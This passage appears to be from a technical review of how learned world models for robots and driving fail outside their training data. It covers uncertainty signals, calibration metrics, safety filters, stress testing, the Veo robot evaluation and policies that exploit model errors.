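The experiments show several ways in which a list of the lowest and highest values of each property in the training data would misdescribe a competence region.

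The region covered by training data can have gaps. Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, and when it was tested on intermediate speeds, the predicted speeds drifted towards one of those two ranges. The model did well when the gap was narrower. Adding some of the missing speeds also helped, even with the total number of videos unchanged. In a similar test with two colliding balls, they withheld blocks of speed combinations. The model predicted a withheld block well if training data surrounded it, and badly if it lay outside the training data. Interpolation is fairly safe when the neighbouring examples are close enough, but only a test can establish how close they must be. *OneWorld* (2026) includes such a test, withholding intermediate values of two physical properties at once.

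In the corners of the region, where familiar values meet in new combinations, a model's accuracy depends on how many combinations the training data cover. Errors there may affect only part of a prediction. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested a learned ocean model on the climate of 6,000 years ago, when heating patterns differed but most individual values were within the training range. The model reproduced the large-scale patterns and the seasons but simulated processes in the ocean interior poorly. Versions with a lower average error did not always do better on this test.

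A model can stay accurate slightly beyond the range of its training data. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, and the models could draw circles with radii of up to 24 pixels but failed from 27 on. Where accuracy ends can also depend on chance. The team trained ten models to draw arrows at angles from 45 to 315 degrees, changing only the random starting point. Four of them drew the missing angles almost perfectly, and three were off by more than 30 degrees on average. Testing one model therefore doesn't establish where another model trained the same way is reliable.

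A tester also cannot check each property separately, because an unfamiliar value of one can reduce accuracy on another. In a model that controlled size, position, shape and colour together, an unfamiliar position reduced accuracy on shape from 100 to 32 percent, even though the requested shapes were familiar. Accuracy on colour stayed at 100 percent, and an unfamiliar size did not affect position or shape.

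Extrapolation failures are particularly risky because the wrong predictions often resemble the training data. The model trained on fast balls made slow balls move too fast, and FourCastNet underestimated the strength of severe storms. If a robot's learned environment failed in the same way, a cup heavier than any in its recordings would move like a lighter one, and the video might look normal.

### From balls and storms to robots and cars

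These experiments show that a model can do very well on familiar data and still fail just outside it, but they don't show where a robot or driving model would start to fail. The ball videos contain no actions, and the models tested on them are small and mostly trained from scratch. Weather is as complex as a street scene, but FourCastNet works with measured quantities such as wind and pressure on a grid, not camera images, and its forecasts don't respond to a policy's actions.

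Interpolation may be less reliable for robots than for balls, because tiny differences at contact can change the outcome. Even in the simple simulator, Kang and colleagues' models went wrong when a ball was almost exactly as wide as the gap below it, since a one-pixel difference decided whether it would pass. In *WorldFailBench*, a 20-degree difference in a bottle's orientation separated constant success from constant failure, which suggests that gaps in a robot's training data would have to be very narrow around such thresholds.

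Some evidence comes from models that respond to actions. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) tested models on a simulated robot arm with a joint whose damping, or resistance to motion, was outside the training range. One model's images soon collapsed into an almost uniform blue, while another, which had first received a short clip of the arm moving, continued to predict its motion. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) withheld the action labels for parts of a video-game world. In those parts, the model reached 76 percent of the PSNR of one trained with all the labels. Because PSNR is logarithmic, the gap in accuracy is larger than that percentage suggests. If the fully trained model scored 25 decibels, 76 percent would be 19 decibels, which means about four times the squared error.

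A robot developer who starts from a large pretrained video model can't remove heavy cups from the model's original training data but can leave them out of the robot recordings used for fine-tuning. This would show whether the robot recordings need to include heavy cups, but not whether the model learned about them from general video. Repeating the full experiment from scratch takes a lot of computing even for a modest model. Each version of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four processors, so the 25 versions needed roughly 700 processor-days.

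## Whether the model knows when it is wrong

A developer can compute a score alongside each prediction that rises when the prediction is likely to be wrong. This takes less computation than withholding data and retraining. The developer could then discard doubtful rollouts, or stop the robot before it acts on one. MOReL and MOPO already use such a score to keep a policy inside the known region.

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is partly random or because the model lacks data. A cup on the edge of a shelf may fall or stay, and more recordings would not settle which. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. If the recordings contain no cups with handles, the model's uncertainty about such cups is epistemic, and recordings of them would reduce it. Only epistemic uncertainty shows where the model's competence region ends, so a measure that combines the two also flags predictions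 that are uncertain only because of chance.

### Three signals

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions are similar where the data determine the answer and tend to differ more elsewhere. Training several copies of a large video model costs too much, so some developers instead train a few small networks to predict the model's next internal state. Others generate several videos from one model and measure how much they differ, although this also captures aleatoric uncertainty.

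A developer can check whether a transition is unfamiliar without extra copies of the model by measuring its distance from the training data. The developer finds the recorded transitions whose internal representations are closest to the current one, and treats a large distance as a sign of unfamiliarity. A related method fits a probability density to the recorded data and treats a low density as the same sign.

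A probe is a small network that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the model's output will be close to a recording of what really happened. It learns from the model's errors, so training it requires such recordings.

### Grading a signal

To measure calibration, evaluators sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. If n is the number of predictions and |Bₘ| the number in bin m, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

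$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 80 percent confidence and gets 70 right, then makes another 100 with 60 percent confidence and gets 60 right. The ECE is 0.05 and the MCE is 0.10. Assigning 65 percent confidence to all 200 predictions would reduce the ECE to zero, but the confidence would no longer help distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

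AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a signal separates two groups. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the signal tends to give familiar cases the higher scores. Even an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that the signal catches wrong predictions, since a model can be right about an unfamiliar cup and wrong about a familiar one.

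For a quantity such as the cup's landing point, evaluators can check interval coverage, the share of real outcomes that fall inside the model's intervals. A 90 percent interval should contain the real landing point in 90 percent of trials. Intervals as wide as the table would always contain it, so evaluators also need to check the width.

The last measure is a curve showing how the error rate among accepted predictions changes with the share accepted. Suppose a developer has 100 predictions of where the cup ends up, each with an uncertainty score, and comparing them with the real outcomes shows that 18 are wrong.

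| Accept if the score is below | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Error rate | Correct predictions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 11 | 12% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 5 | 7% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 44 |

Lowering the limit from 0.3 to 0.2 removes six errors and 14 correct predictions. Lowering it again to 0.1 removes only three more errors, along with another 27 correct predictions. Two wrong predictions score low enough to pass even the strictest limit. The best limit depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal.

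### Confidence for each part of the image

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, a method that estimates confidence for each small region of each frame generated by a video model. The model predicts robot camera images from commands, and it represents video in compressed form as a grid of numbers called latents. The researchers trained a probe that takes the robot's commands and the activations from the model's next-to-last layer, and outputs a probability q that each latent is accurate. A generated latent counts as accurate if it differs from the matching latent of the real recording by no more than a threshold.

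One of the losses used to train the probe is the Brier score, (q − y)², where y is 1 for an accurate latent and 0 for an inaccurate one. If a latent is accurate with probability p, the average score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest when q = p. Overstating or understating the confidence therefore makes the score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The probe's training leaves the video model unchanged. A final step turns the confidences into a heat map over the image, with doubtful regions in red.

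The team built three versions of the probe: one for a single fixed threshold, one that sorts errors into bins, and one that accepts any threshold at run time. They trained on Bridge and tested on 110 held-out recordings. They then trained and tested the adjustable version on DROID, using 83 held-out recordings, and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0728 and a maximum calibration error (MCE) of 0.174.

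To test the model under unfamiliar conditions, the researchers recorded 50 trajectories with a physical WidowX arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes: new background objects, coloured lighting, extra clutter, new target objects or arrangements, and items attached to the gripper, such as a towel. The video model then generated its own version of each trajectory from the same commands. Its confidence was off by about 10 percentage points on average (ECE 0.0998) and 17 in the worst bin (MCE 0.171). In the examples shown, the heat maps marked places where the generated video had gone wrong, such as parts of a scene that the model recoloured under extreme lighting.

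This is encouraging, because the theoretical guarantee holds only for conditions like those in training. But the average covers a huge number of image regions from only 50 recordings. Much of a robot video is easy background, so the ECE could be low even if the confidence were badly wrong in the few regions around the gripper. The claim that C3 detects unfamiliar inputs rests on this calibration result and on example heat maps, not on an AUROC.

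Confidence was also only weakly correlated with error. On Bridge, the correlation was −0.373 for the fixed-threshold version and −0.172 for the adjustable one, and on DROID it was −0.149. In a separate comparison, the variance among several generated videos correlated with error slightly more strongly than C3's confidence did (0.42 against −0.36), but it requires much more computation. The signs are expected to differ because variance should rise with error and confidence should fall.

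C3 defines accuracy as closeness to the recording's latents, which correlates with the image score LPIPS at 0.73. Like image scores, this measure might therefore treat a cup hovering just above the shelf as accurate. Calibration also depended on how the model generated its videos. When Mei and colleagues used diffusion forcing, which gives frames different amounts of noise, the ECE rose to about 0.33 because the probe became far too cautious. A developer who changes the generation method has to check the calibration again.

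### Agreement without accuracy

The members of an ensemble can agree and all be wrong. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained an ensemble on a function that falls with the square of the distance from a centre, then tested it at distances outside the training range. The average error was 2.42, but the disagreement among members was only about 0.22, or 9% of the error.

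This happens because the networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which make the output a chain of straight pieces. Inside the training range, short pieces follow the curve closely. Beyond the last data point, nothing makes the line bend, so the final piece continues indefinitely. The ensemble members all fit the same data near the edge, so their final pieces have similar slopes.

Suppose two networks learn y = x² from points up to x = 3, where the slope is 6. If they continue from (3, 9) in straight lines with slopes of 5.9 and 6.1, they predict 26.7 and 27.3 at x = 6. The predictions differ by only 0.6, but both are about 9 below the true value of 36. Adding more networks of the same kind would not help.

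Rocha and colleagues also tested an ensemble with circular symmetry built in. Its error was only 0.046 at unseen angles but 4.88 at unseen distances. Disagreement among its members was larger than the error at unseen angles but again unreliable at unseen distances, so it worked as a warning only where the predictions were already accurate.

They make a similar case against using distance from the training data to decide when a model should refuse to answer, with a periodic function as the example. Someone who knew the function was periodic could use the training data alone to work out its values at some distant points. On average, those points were farther from the data than the points whose values nobody could work out, so a model that refused by distance would refuse the wrong ones. But the ensemble had errors above 4 on both groups, for a function that stays between −1 and 1, so it would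 have been right to refuse both. The objection applies only to a model that has learned the repeating pattern.

These networks learned simple functions of two coordinates, so 0.09 is a poor guide to the size of the problem in a video model. Networks with bounded outputs or normalised layers often settle towards a constant instead of following a line, which may be harder to notice. The general point still applies, because networks trained on the same data in the same way can share an error.

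### Wrong predictions that look familiar

In a long rollout, the model's estimated uncertainty can also fall while its error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of learned environment used in the Dreamer systems on four simulated control tasks, measuring uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of five networks. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and ran the same actions in a physics simulator to find the true positions. When the starting state was unfamiliar, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the position error kept growing.

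The rollouts seemed to drift towards states that were common in the training data. The networks' predictions agree there even if the imagined state is wrong, because each network only predicts the next step from that state. The drift resembles the ball videos of Kang and colleagues, in which unfamiliar motion turned into familiar motion. The model also consistently predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave, probably because the policy did well in the common states. Berger and colleagues treat the drift as an observation, since they saw it by inspecting two-dimensional plots. The evidence that disagreement fell and error grew is firmer, since it comes from 500 rollouts for each setting.

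A model that responds too weakly to commands creates the same problem in a single step. Suppose changing the command moves the cup 10 millimetres further in reality but only 2 millimetres further in the model. The prediction is wrong by 8 millimetres, but it is only 2 millimetres from a familiar prediction, so a distance score barely rises.

In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a simulated steering task only on collision-free runs, which contained little variety of steering near the obstacle. When they changed the steering there, the average nearest-neighbour distance stayed below the alarm threshold however large the change, and in some cases ensemble disagreement fell. To address this, they added a training term that makes the model respond more strongly to commands in well-recorded regions. They report better detection and safer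 planning, although a stronger response is not necessarily the correct one.

### From an alarm to a safe action

A warning that the model may be wrong prevents an accident only if the robot has a safe action to take. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter called UNISafe that replaces a policy's risky actions with safer ones. For the robot-arm tasks, it uses an ensemble of five small networks that each predict the model's next internal state and a spread around it. UNISafe measures the spread of the combined prediction and subtracts the average spread of the individual predictions, which leaves mostly epistemic uncertainty.

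The alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets limits from held-out data. For each of 100 held-out recordings of a simulated block task, the team found the level of disagreement that only 5 percent of steps exceeded. The threshold is the 96th smallest of these levels. For a new recording of the same kind, there is at least a 95 percent chance that no more than 5 percent of its steps will exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed alarms on unfamiliar data, because the calibration recordings include only familiar data.

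UNISafe then treats every transition above the threshold as a failure, just like a dropped block. Inside the learned environment, it trains a fallback policy to stay as far from failure as possible, and a safety value that estimates how close the robot would come to failure even under that policy. The value depends on the worst moment of a rollout, so a rollout that exceeds the threshold at one step still counts as a failure even if it later returns to familiar states.

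Before each action, UNISafe checks both the disagreement and the safety value. If both are acceptable, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. In an extended version, the robot halts and waits for a person if the fallback action would also exceed the threshold.

In the block task, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. The team ran two policies, each with and without filters. One had learned by trial and error in the simulator, and the other from 200 safe demonstrations.

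| Policy | Filter | Safe success (%) | Failure (%) | Unfinished (%) | Actions replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Trial and error | Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Trial and error | UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Trial and error | UNISafe, both kinds of uncertainty mixed | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |
| Demonstrations | None | 52 | 44 | 4 | 0 |
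| Demonstrations | UNISafe | 57 | 15 | 28 | 38 |

For the first policy, UNISafe halved the failure rate and raised the success rate. The version that mixed the two kinds of uncertainty failed slightly less often but left many more attempts unfinished, although Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate. For the second policy, failures fell by 29 percentage points but successes rose by only 5, because most of the failures that the filter prevented became unfinished attempts.

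A penalty like MOPO's was a poor substitute for a filter. A policy trained with such a penalty failed in 63 percent of runs. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced failures to 26 percent but left 33 percent of runs unfinished.

The effect of the threshold is clearest in a simpler test, where a simulated car had to avoid zones it had never entered in training. The team could calculate exactly which states were safe.

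| Threshold | Unsafe states passed as safe (%) | Safe states refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 3.3 | 14.8 |
| Calibrated | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Raised by 0.3 | 56.1 | 1.3 |

The same test shows why a signal should take the action into account. A density fitted to both states and actions misclassified 12 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 44 percent for one fitted to states alone. The predicted state after an unfamiliar action often looks familiar, as it did in the steering task.

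UNISafe helped most when recordings of failures were scarce. In another version of the car test, the team averaged accuracy on safe states with accuracy on unsafe states. Without recordings of random driving, UNISafe scored 0.84, while a filter that covered only known failures scored 0.50, no better than guessing. With 500 random recordings, both scored 0.97.

The strongest evidence from a physical robot is a Jenga test, in which an arm pulls a block from a tower. The team replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8 percent of replays with UNISafe and in 82 percent with the filter for known failures, even though the team had set that filter to intervene earlier than UNISafe. But all 50 sequences were dangerous, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt safe play. The blocks were also arranged the same way throughout.

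### Measuring the evidence behind each step

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, obtain an uncertainty signal without an ensemble or a separate probe. Many learned environments output a score for each possible next state and convert the scores into probabilities. The new system, LucidWM, instead treats the scores as amounts of evidence. If their total is S, the uncertainty, which the paper calls doubt, is

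$$u = \frac{W}{W+S},$$

where W is a constant. With W = 2, evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 0.01, and evidence of 2 gives a doubt of 0.5. During training, one term pulls all evidence towards zero, and only recorded transitions hold it up. Low doubt becomes high trust, and LucidWM multiplies trust along the rollout. Ten steps with a trust of 0.95 each leave a total of 0.60, so an unfamiliar step lowers trust in everything after it. This addresses the fading warnings that Berger and colleagues observed.

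In one test, the team opened a sealed door in a simulated maze and checked whether the signal could tell views of the new room from familiar views. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.96 in four learned environments. In the DreamerV3-based environment, all 11 rival signals scored below 0.5, including an ensemble at 0.21. The new room's familiar walls led to sharp predictions, which the rival methods count as a sign of familiarity. The signal had access to the camera image in this test, so the result shows how well it detects a changed world, not how well it detects a bad forecast.

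In a simulated cheetah task, discarding the least trusted fifth of imagined steps removed 32 percent of the forecast error. Part of this gain comes from the steps' position, because errors grow along a rollout. Across three tasks, discarding steps by position alone worked about as well. Among steps at the same position, discarding the least trusted removed up to 23 percent of the error.

LucidWM also raised an alarm before each of 20 consecutive falls, while entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are, gave no signal before any of them. This doesn't show how often the alarm sounds when no fall follows. In the maze, an agent that turned back when its doubt stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 for the same agent without the rule. That comparison comes from a single run, but across the altered mazes, 143 of 145 such interventions happened inside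 a changed room. All of these tests used simulated worlds.

### What the signal can establish on its own

High disagreement between networks reveals an error even without a real outcome to compare against. If two networks predict different landing points for the same cup, at least one is wrong, and the developer has a reason to stop or collect more data. Agreement doesn't show that the predictions are right, because the networks may share an error. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the transition is familiar.

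Held-out recordings can show whether a signal is calibrated for the policies and scenes they contain. A new policy may take the model into situations where the signal behaves differently, so the developer also needs real outcomes from that policy. The most useful outcomes come from a random sample of the cases the signal accepts, since the developer intends to rely on those predictions. If the sampled predictions all match what happens on the robot, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate among accepted cases, which low uncertainty scores alone would not provide.

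## Altering scenes and searching for failures

A random sample of real trials shows how reliable a learned environment is in typical cases, but it seldom contains rare failures. The simplest way to look for those is to change one condition of a scene and hold the rest fixed. If the cup policy works with a white cup on a bare table, developers add only a tablecloth, then change only the cup, and note how far the success rate falls each time. Alternatively, an algorithm can search for conditions that make the policy fail. Both methods take little work in a learned environment because nobody has to arrange the scene. A failure found there is only a prediction, so the developers then recreate the scene physically and run the policy on the robot.

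### The Veo robot study

The most complete example is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025. The Gemini Robotics Team compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on physical two-armed robots. They tested eight versions of one robot policy on five pick-and-place tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box.

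They first tested ordinary conditions, similar to the data used to train both the policies and the video model. Across trials, they varied the objects, backdrops and instructions, which they rephrased, misspelled, translated or made more or less specific. The predicted success rates ranked the eight policies correctly and correlated strongly with the real rates, but were too low.

To alter a scene, the team gave an image generator a photograph from the robot's overhead camera and a description of the change. A second version of Veo 2 then produced matching images for the other three cameras. If the change introduced a new object to handle, the team also rewrote the instruction. They then rebuilt the scenes as closely as they could with real cloths, soft toys and household objects, and ran five of the policies in them.

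The video model predicted that toys of either size would lower the best policy's success rate the least, a coloured cloth more, and a new object the most. Across the four kinds of change, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.06 and the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. With only four points, a correlation that high would occur about 7 percent of the time even if the predictions were unrelated to reality. The MMRV is also above zero, so the predicted ranking was not perfect. If the only error was a single swapped pair, the real success rates of those two conditions differed by about 12 percentage points.

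The team also compared the five policies with each other under each change. The predictions were most accurate for backgrounds and toys. With new objects, every policy did so badly that there was little to rank. In the videos, many of the best policy's failures with new objects seemed to come from reaching for the wrong thing. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana. A developer could collect more demonstrations with varied objects, but should first confirm on the robot that the policy fails this way, because the learned environments in WorldFailBench often placed failures at the wrong stage of a task.

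### Hazards found in generated scenes

Some scenes are too dangerous to set up for a first test. The team generated such scenes and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to filter them. A scene had to contain a hazard, and the safe action had to depend on both the image and the request. The request also had to leave a choice open, such as which of two bottles to pick up, where to put an object down, or how to hold a knife. The team left out requests that are dangerous in themselves, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without running the policy.

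In one generated scene, a person's hand was near a red block. The robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched the hand as it reached for the block. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This is good evidence that a video model can reveal real hazards before anyone is exposed to them. The study gives examples but no counts, so it doesn't establish how often such predictions are right.

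The team reports several limits. The predicted success rates were too low in the altered scenes as well. Contact with small objects was often wrong, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. Episodes lasted eight seconds, while many household tasks take minutes.

People also had to score every video. The team plans to automate this, but a lenient automated judge would miss failures that the test is meant to find. In *RoboWorld*'s manual check of about 100 generated videos, the automated judge scored them about one point higher on average than people did, on a scale where 5 means success. It gave 4 or 5 to some videos in which the scene had hardly changed.

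### The policy's boundary and the environment's boundary

A predicted failure in an altered scene can have two causes. The scene may have crossed the policy's boundary, which separates the conditions in which the policy succeeds from those in which it fails, or the environment's boundary, which is the edge of its competence region, beyond which its predictions are no longer accurate enough. Suppose developers turn the cup's handle away from the arm, and the success rate in the video model drops from 80 to 20 percent. The policy may be unable to grasp a cup turned this way, or the video model may wrongly show the cup slipping from a good grasp.

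Real trials can help show whether a failure comes from the policy or the video model. Running the policy on the robot with the handle turned away shows whether it fails there too. The developers can then feed the commands from those runs into the video model and compare its predictions with the recordings. Because the actions are the same in both, a mismatch suggests an error in the video model. In the Veo study, the changes that most reduced the best policy's performance in the model also reduced it most in reality. This suggests that the changes went beyond what the policy could handle without taking the video model far outside the conditions where it is reliable.

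Policies and learned environments may often fail in similar scenes. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a single network that chooses a robot's actions and predicts the images that will follow. In simulated scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, the policy succeeded in 85 percent of the episodes with the most accurate predictions and 27 percent of those with the least accurate. In familiar scenes, success stayed between 86 and 96 percent except in the 6 percent of episodes with the largest prediction errors. Using one network for both tasks may exaggerate the link, since an unfamiliar scene can disrupt both its actions and its predictions. Failed attempts may also be harder to predict than successful ones. But if the pattern also holds when the policy and the learned environment are separate models, the environment will be least reliable where the policy starts to fail.

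Zhang and colleagues measured how well learned environments identify where small scene changes sharply lower a policy's success rate. In two conventional simulators, they varied an object's position, orientation or size in small steps and ran a policy ten times at each setting. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring settings per simulator whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They remeasured the rates with new random seeds so that pairs chosen by luck would not exaggerate the drops. They then ran the same policy ten times at both settings of each pair in each learned environment. The table gives the results for the RoboTwin simulator.

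| What changed | Right direction, best environment (%) | Right direction, simulator run again (%) | Smallest average error in the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5 | 100 | 45.9 |
| Orientation | 59.0 | 95 | 49.2 |
| Size | 75.8 | 100 | 50.0 |

The environments also made the policies look less sensitive to scene changes than they were. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the predicted change in success was smaller than the change in the simulator. This is partly due to the design, because all the pairs had large drops in the simulator, and an environment whose success rates barely respond to the scene would understate every drop. The design also can't detect when an environment shows a drop that doesn't exist.

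### Four outcomes, and the one that replays miss

Comparing a predicted failure with reality has four possible results.

| | The robot fails | The robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure predicted** | Confirmed hazard | False alarm |
| **Success predicted** | Missed hazard | Confirmed success |

If developers replay only the predicted failures, as the Veo team did with its safety scenes, they can't tell how many failures the model missed. Suppose the cup policy runs in 1,000 altered scenes and the model predicts 100 failures. The developers rebuild all 100 scenes, and the robot fails in 80, so the model's failure predictions are right 80 percent of the time. The replays would give this same result whether the robot would fail in 5 percent or 30 percent of the other 900 scenes. At 5 percent, the model has missed 45 failures and caught 64 percent of the total. At 30 percent, it has missed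 270 and caught only 23 percent.

To estimate the misses, developers have to rebuild a random sample of the scenes in which the model predicted success. By the rule of three, even if all 60 rebuilt scenes ended in success, the 900 could still include about 45 missed hazards. Rebuilding scenes is expensive, and those with a human hand or a knife require props.

Recordings with known outcomes provide an estimate with less effort. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested a model three-quarters of the way through each recorded attempt. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 10 percent of successful attempts, the model caught 53 percent of failures. Further training to make it more sensitive to failure raised this to 70 percent. The training data included these recordings, so the model may catch fewer failures in new ones.

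The direction of a model's bias affects which error is more common. A model that underestimates success, like the one in the Veo study, tends to raise false alarms, which waste robot time. One that overestimates success tends to miss hazards. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) ran two policies on five tasks, with ten episodes per task on the robot and in the model, and found that Ctrl-World often showed success where the policy had failed from the same starting image. Ma and colleagues report that video models overestimate success in failures that depend on contact, so missed hazards are probably concentrated in grasping and placing.

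### Letting software choose the tests

Changing one condition at a time misses failures that occur only when two conditions change together, such as when a cup is wet and its handle is turned. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since six properties with ten values each give a million scenes. Choosing scenes at random is also slow when failures are rare.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find failures, with the roles reversed. The policy under test stays fixed, and a second agent controls the disturbances around it. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, defines the goal as the most likely path to a failure. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state, the agent looks for the sequence that maximises

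$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

among those that end in failure. Suppose one hard bump with a probability of 0.001 would make the arm drop the cup, and so would two small slips in a row with a probability of 0.05 each. The two slips together have a probability of 0.0025, so the search should return them. Without the probabilities, it might return a freak accident that no developer needs to worry about.

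Lee used this method to find likely near-collisions in a prototype of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The search doesn't require knowledge of the tested system's internals. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, for instance after a software update. In principle, developers could use it to find disturbances that cause a failure in a learned environment but not in a reference simulator, which would help locate where the environment stops being reliable.

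Researchers have since applied the method to self-driving cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning finds more likely failures than an earlier tree search, and does so more efficiently. But the search often returns accidents that no driver could have avoided, and it keeps finding the same few kinds of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a wider range of failures.

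Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first search for failures in a crude simulator that needs little compute. They then use each failure to guide a search in a detailed simulator, starting just before the end of the failure and moving the starting point earlier. This took far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the beginning. A learned environment could replace the crude simulator and a robot the detailed one, although it is hard to start a robot partway through a failure such as a fall.

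Another approach maps the whole boundary between success and failure instead of finding single failures. After each batch of tests, software fits a classifier to the results to estimate the chance of failure in untested conditions. The next tests go where that chance is near one half or where the estimate is least certain, because results there change the boundary most. Suppose the cup policy always succeeds with the handle at 0 degrees and always fails at 90. Testing every degree takes 91 runs, but repeatedly testing the midpoint of the range that contains the change takes only seven runs to locate the boundary to within a degree.

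Real policies succeed only some of the time near the boundary, so each angle needs repeated runs. There may also be more than one boundary. If the policy also fails between 20 and 25 degrees, the halving procedure could easily miss it. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026) applies this kind of search to mobile-phone networks and requires the estimated region to lie entirely inside the true safe region with a stated probability. Finding an exact solution is generally infeasible, partly because the safe region can consist of separate pieces, so the paper uses approximations.

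If all the passes and fails come from a learned environment, the classifier maps the boundary between the policy's passes and failures in that environment. A developer could use this map to plan real trials, running most of them near the predicted boundary and some well inside the predicted safe region to look for missed hazards.

Software can also search for the environment's own errors. In *PROWL* (2026), an agent in a video-game world earns reward whenever the learned environment predicts badly, and the environment then trains on what the agent finds. When the agent had too much freedom, it spun the camera, which made prediction hard but produced little useful training data. Keeping the agent's behaviour close to that of an ordinary player policy suppressed the spinning.

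### Policies that exploit the model

A search for failures returns the most extreme results it can find, and a model's errors can produce extreme results. The search may therefore return failures that would not happen in reality. Similarly, a policy trained to maximize reward may do so by taking advantage of the model's errors, which researchers call model exploitation.

A learned model can overestimate the success rate of the policy that scores best in it, even if the model is right on average. Suppose many candidate policies all succeed 60 percent of the time in reality, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates will appear to succeed about 68 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 76 percent. Training compares far more candidates, and it can also steer a policy towards situations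 where the errors are larger.

The best-known demonstration is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scene from the video game *Doom* where the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. They trained a network on these recordings to imitate the game, then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. A setting called temperature controls how random the imitation is. The table shows average scores, and those for the real game are averaged over 100 episodes.

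| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller had an almost perfect score in the learned game but did worse in the real one than random play, which scored 210. The monsters in this version of the learned game never fired, so the controller had no reason to learn to dodge. In other runs, it found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made such tricks unreliable, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from. Choosing the temperature with the highest score in the learned game would have produced the worst policy for the real one.

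*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) puts the idea in terms of ranking. If J is a policy's value in reality and Ĵ its value in the model, the model is exploitable when there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

The paper proves that such a pair is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. Training may still go well, because the two policies may be almost equally good. For a looser definition of exploitation that allows a tolerance, the paper derives a planning horizon within which it can't occur.

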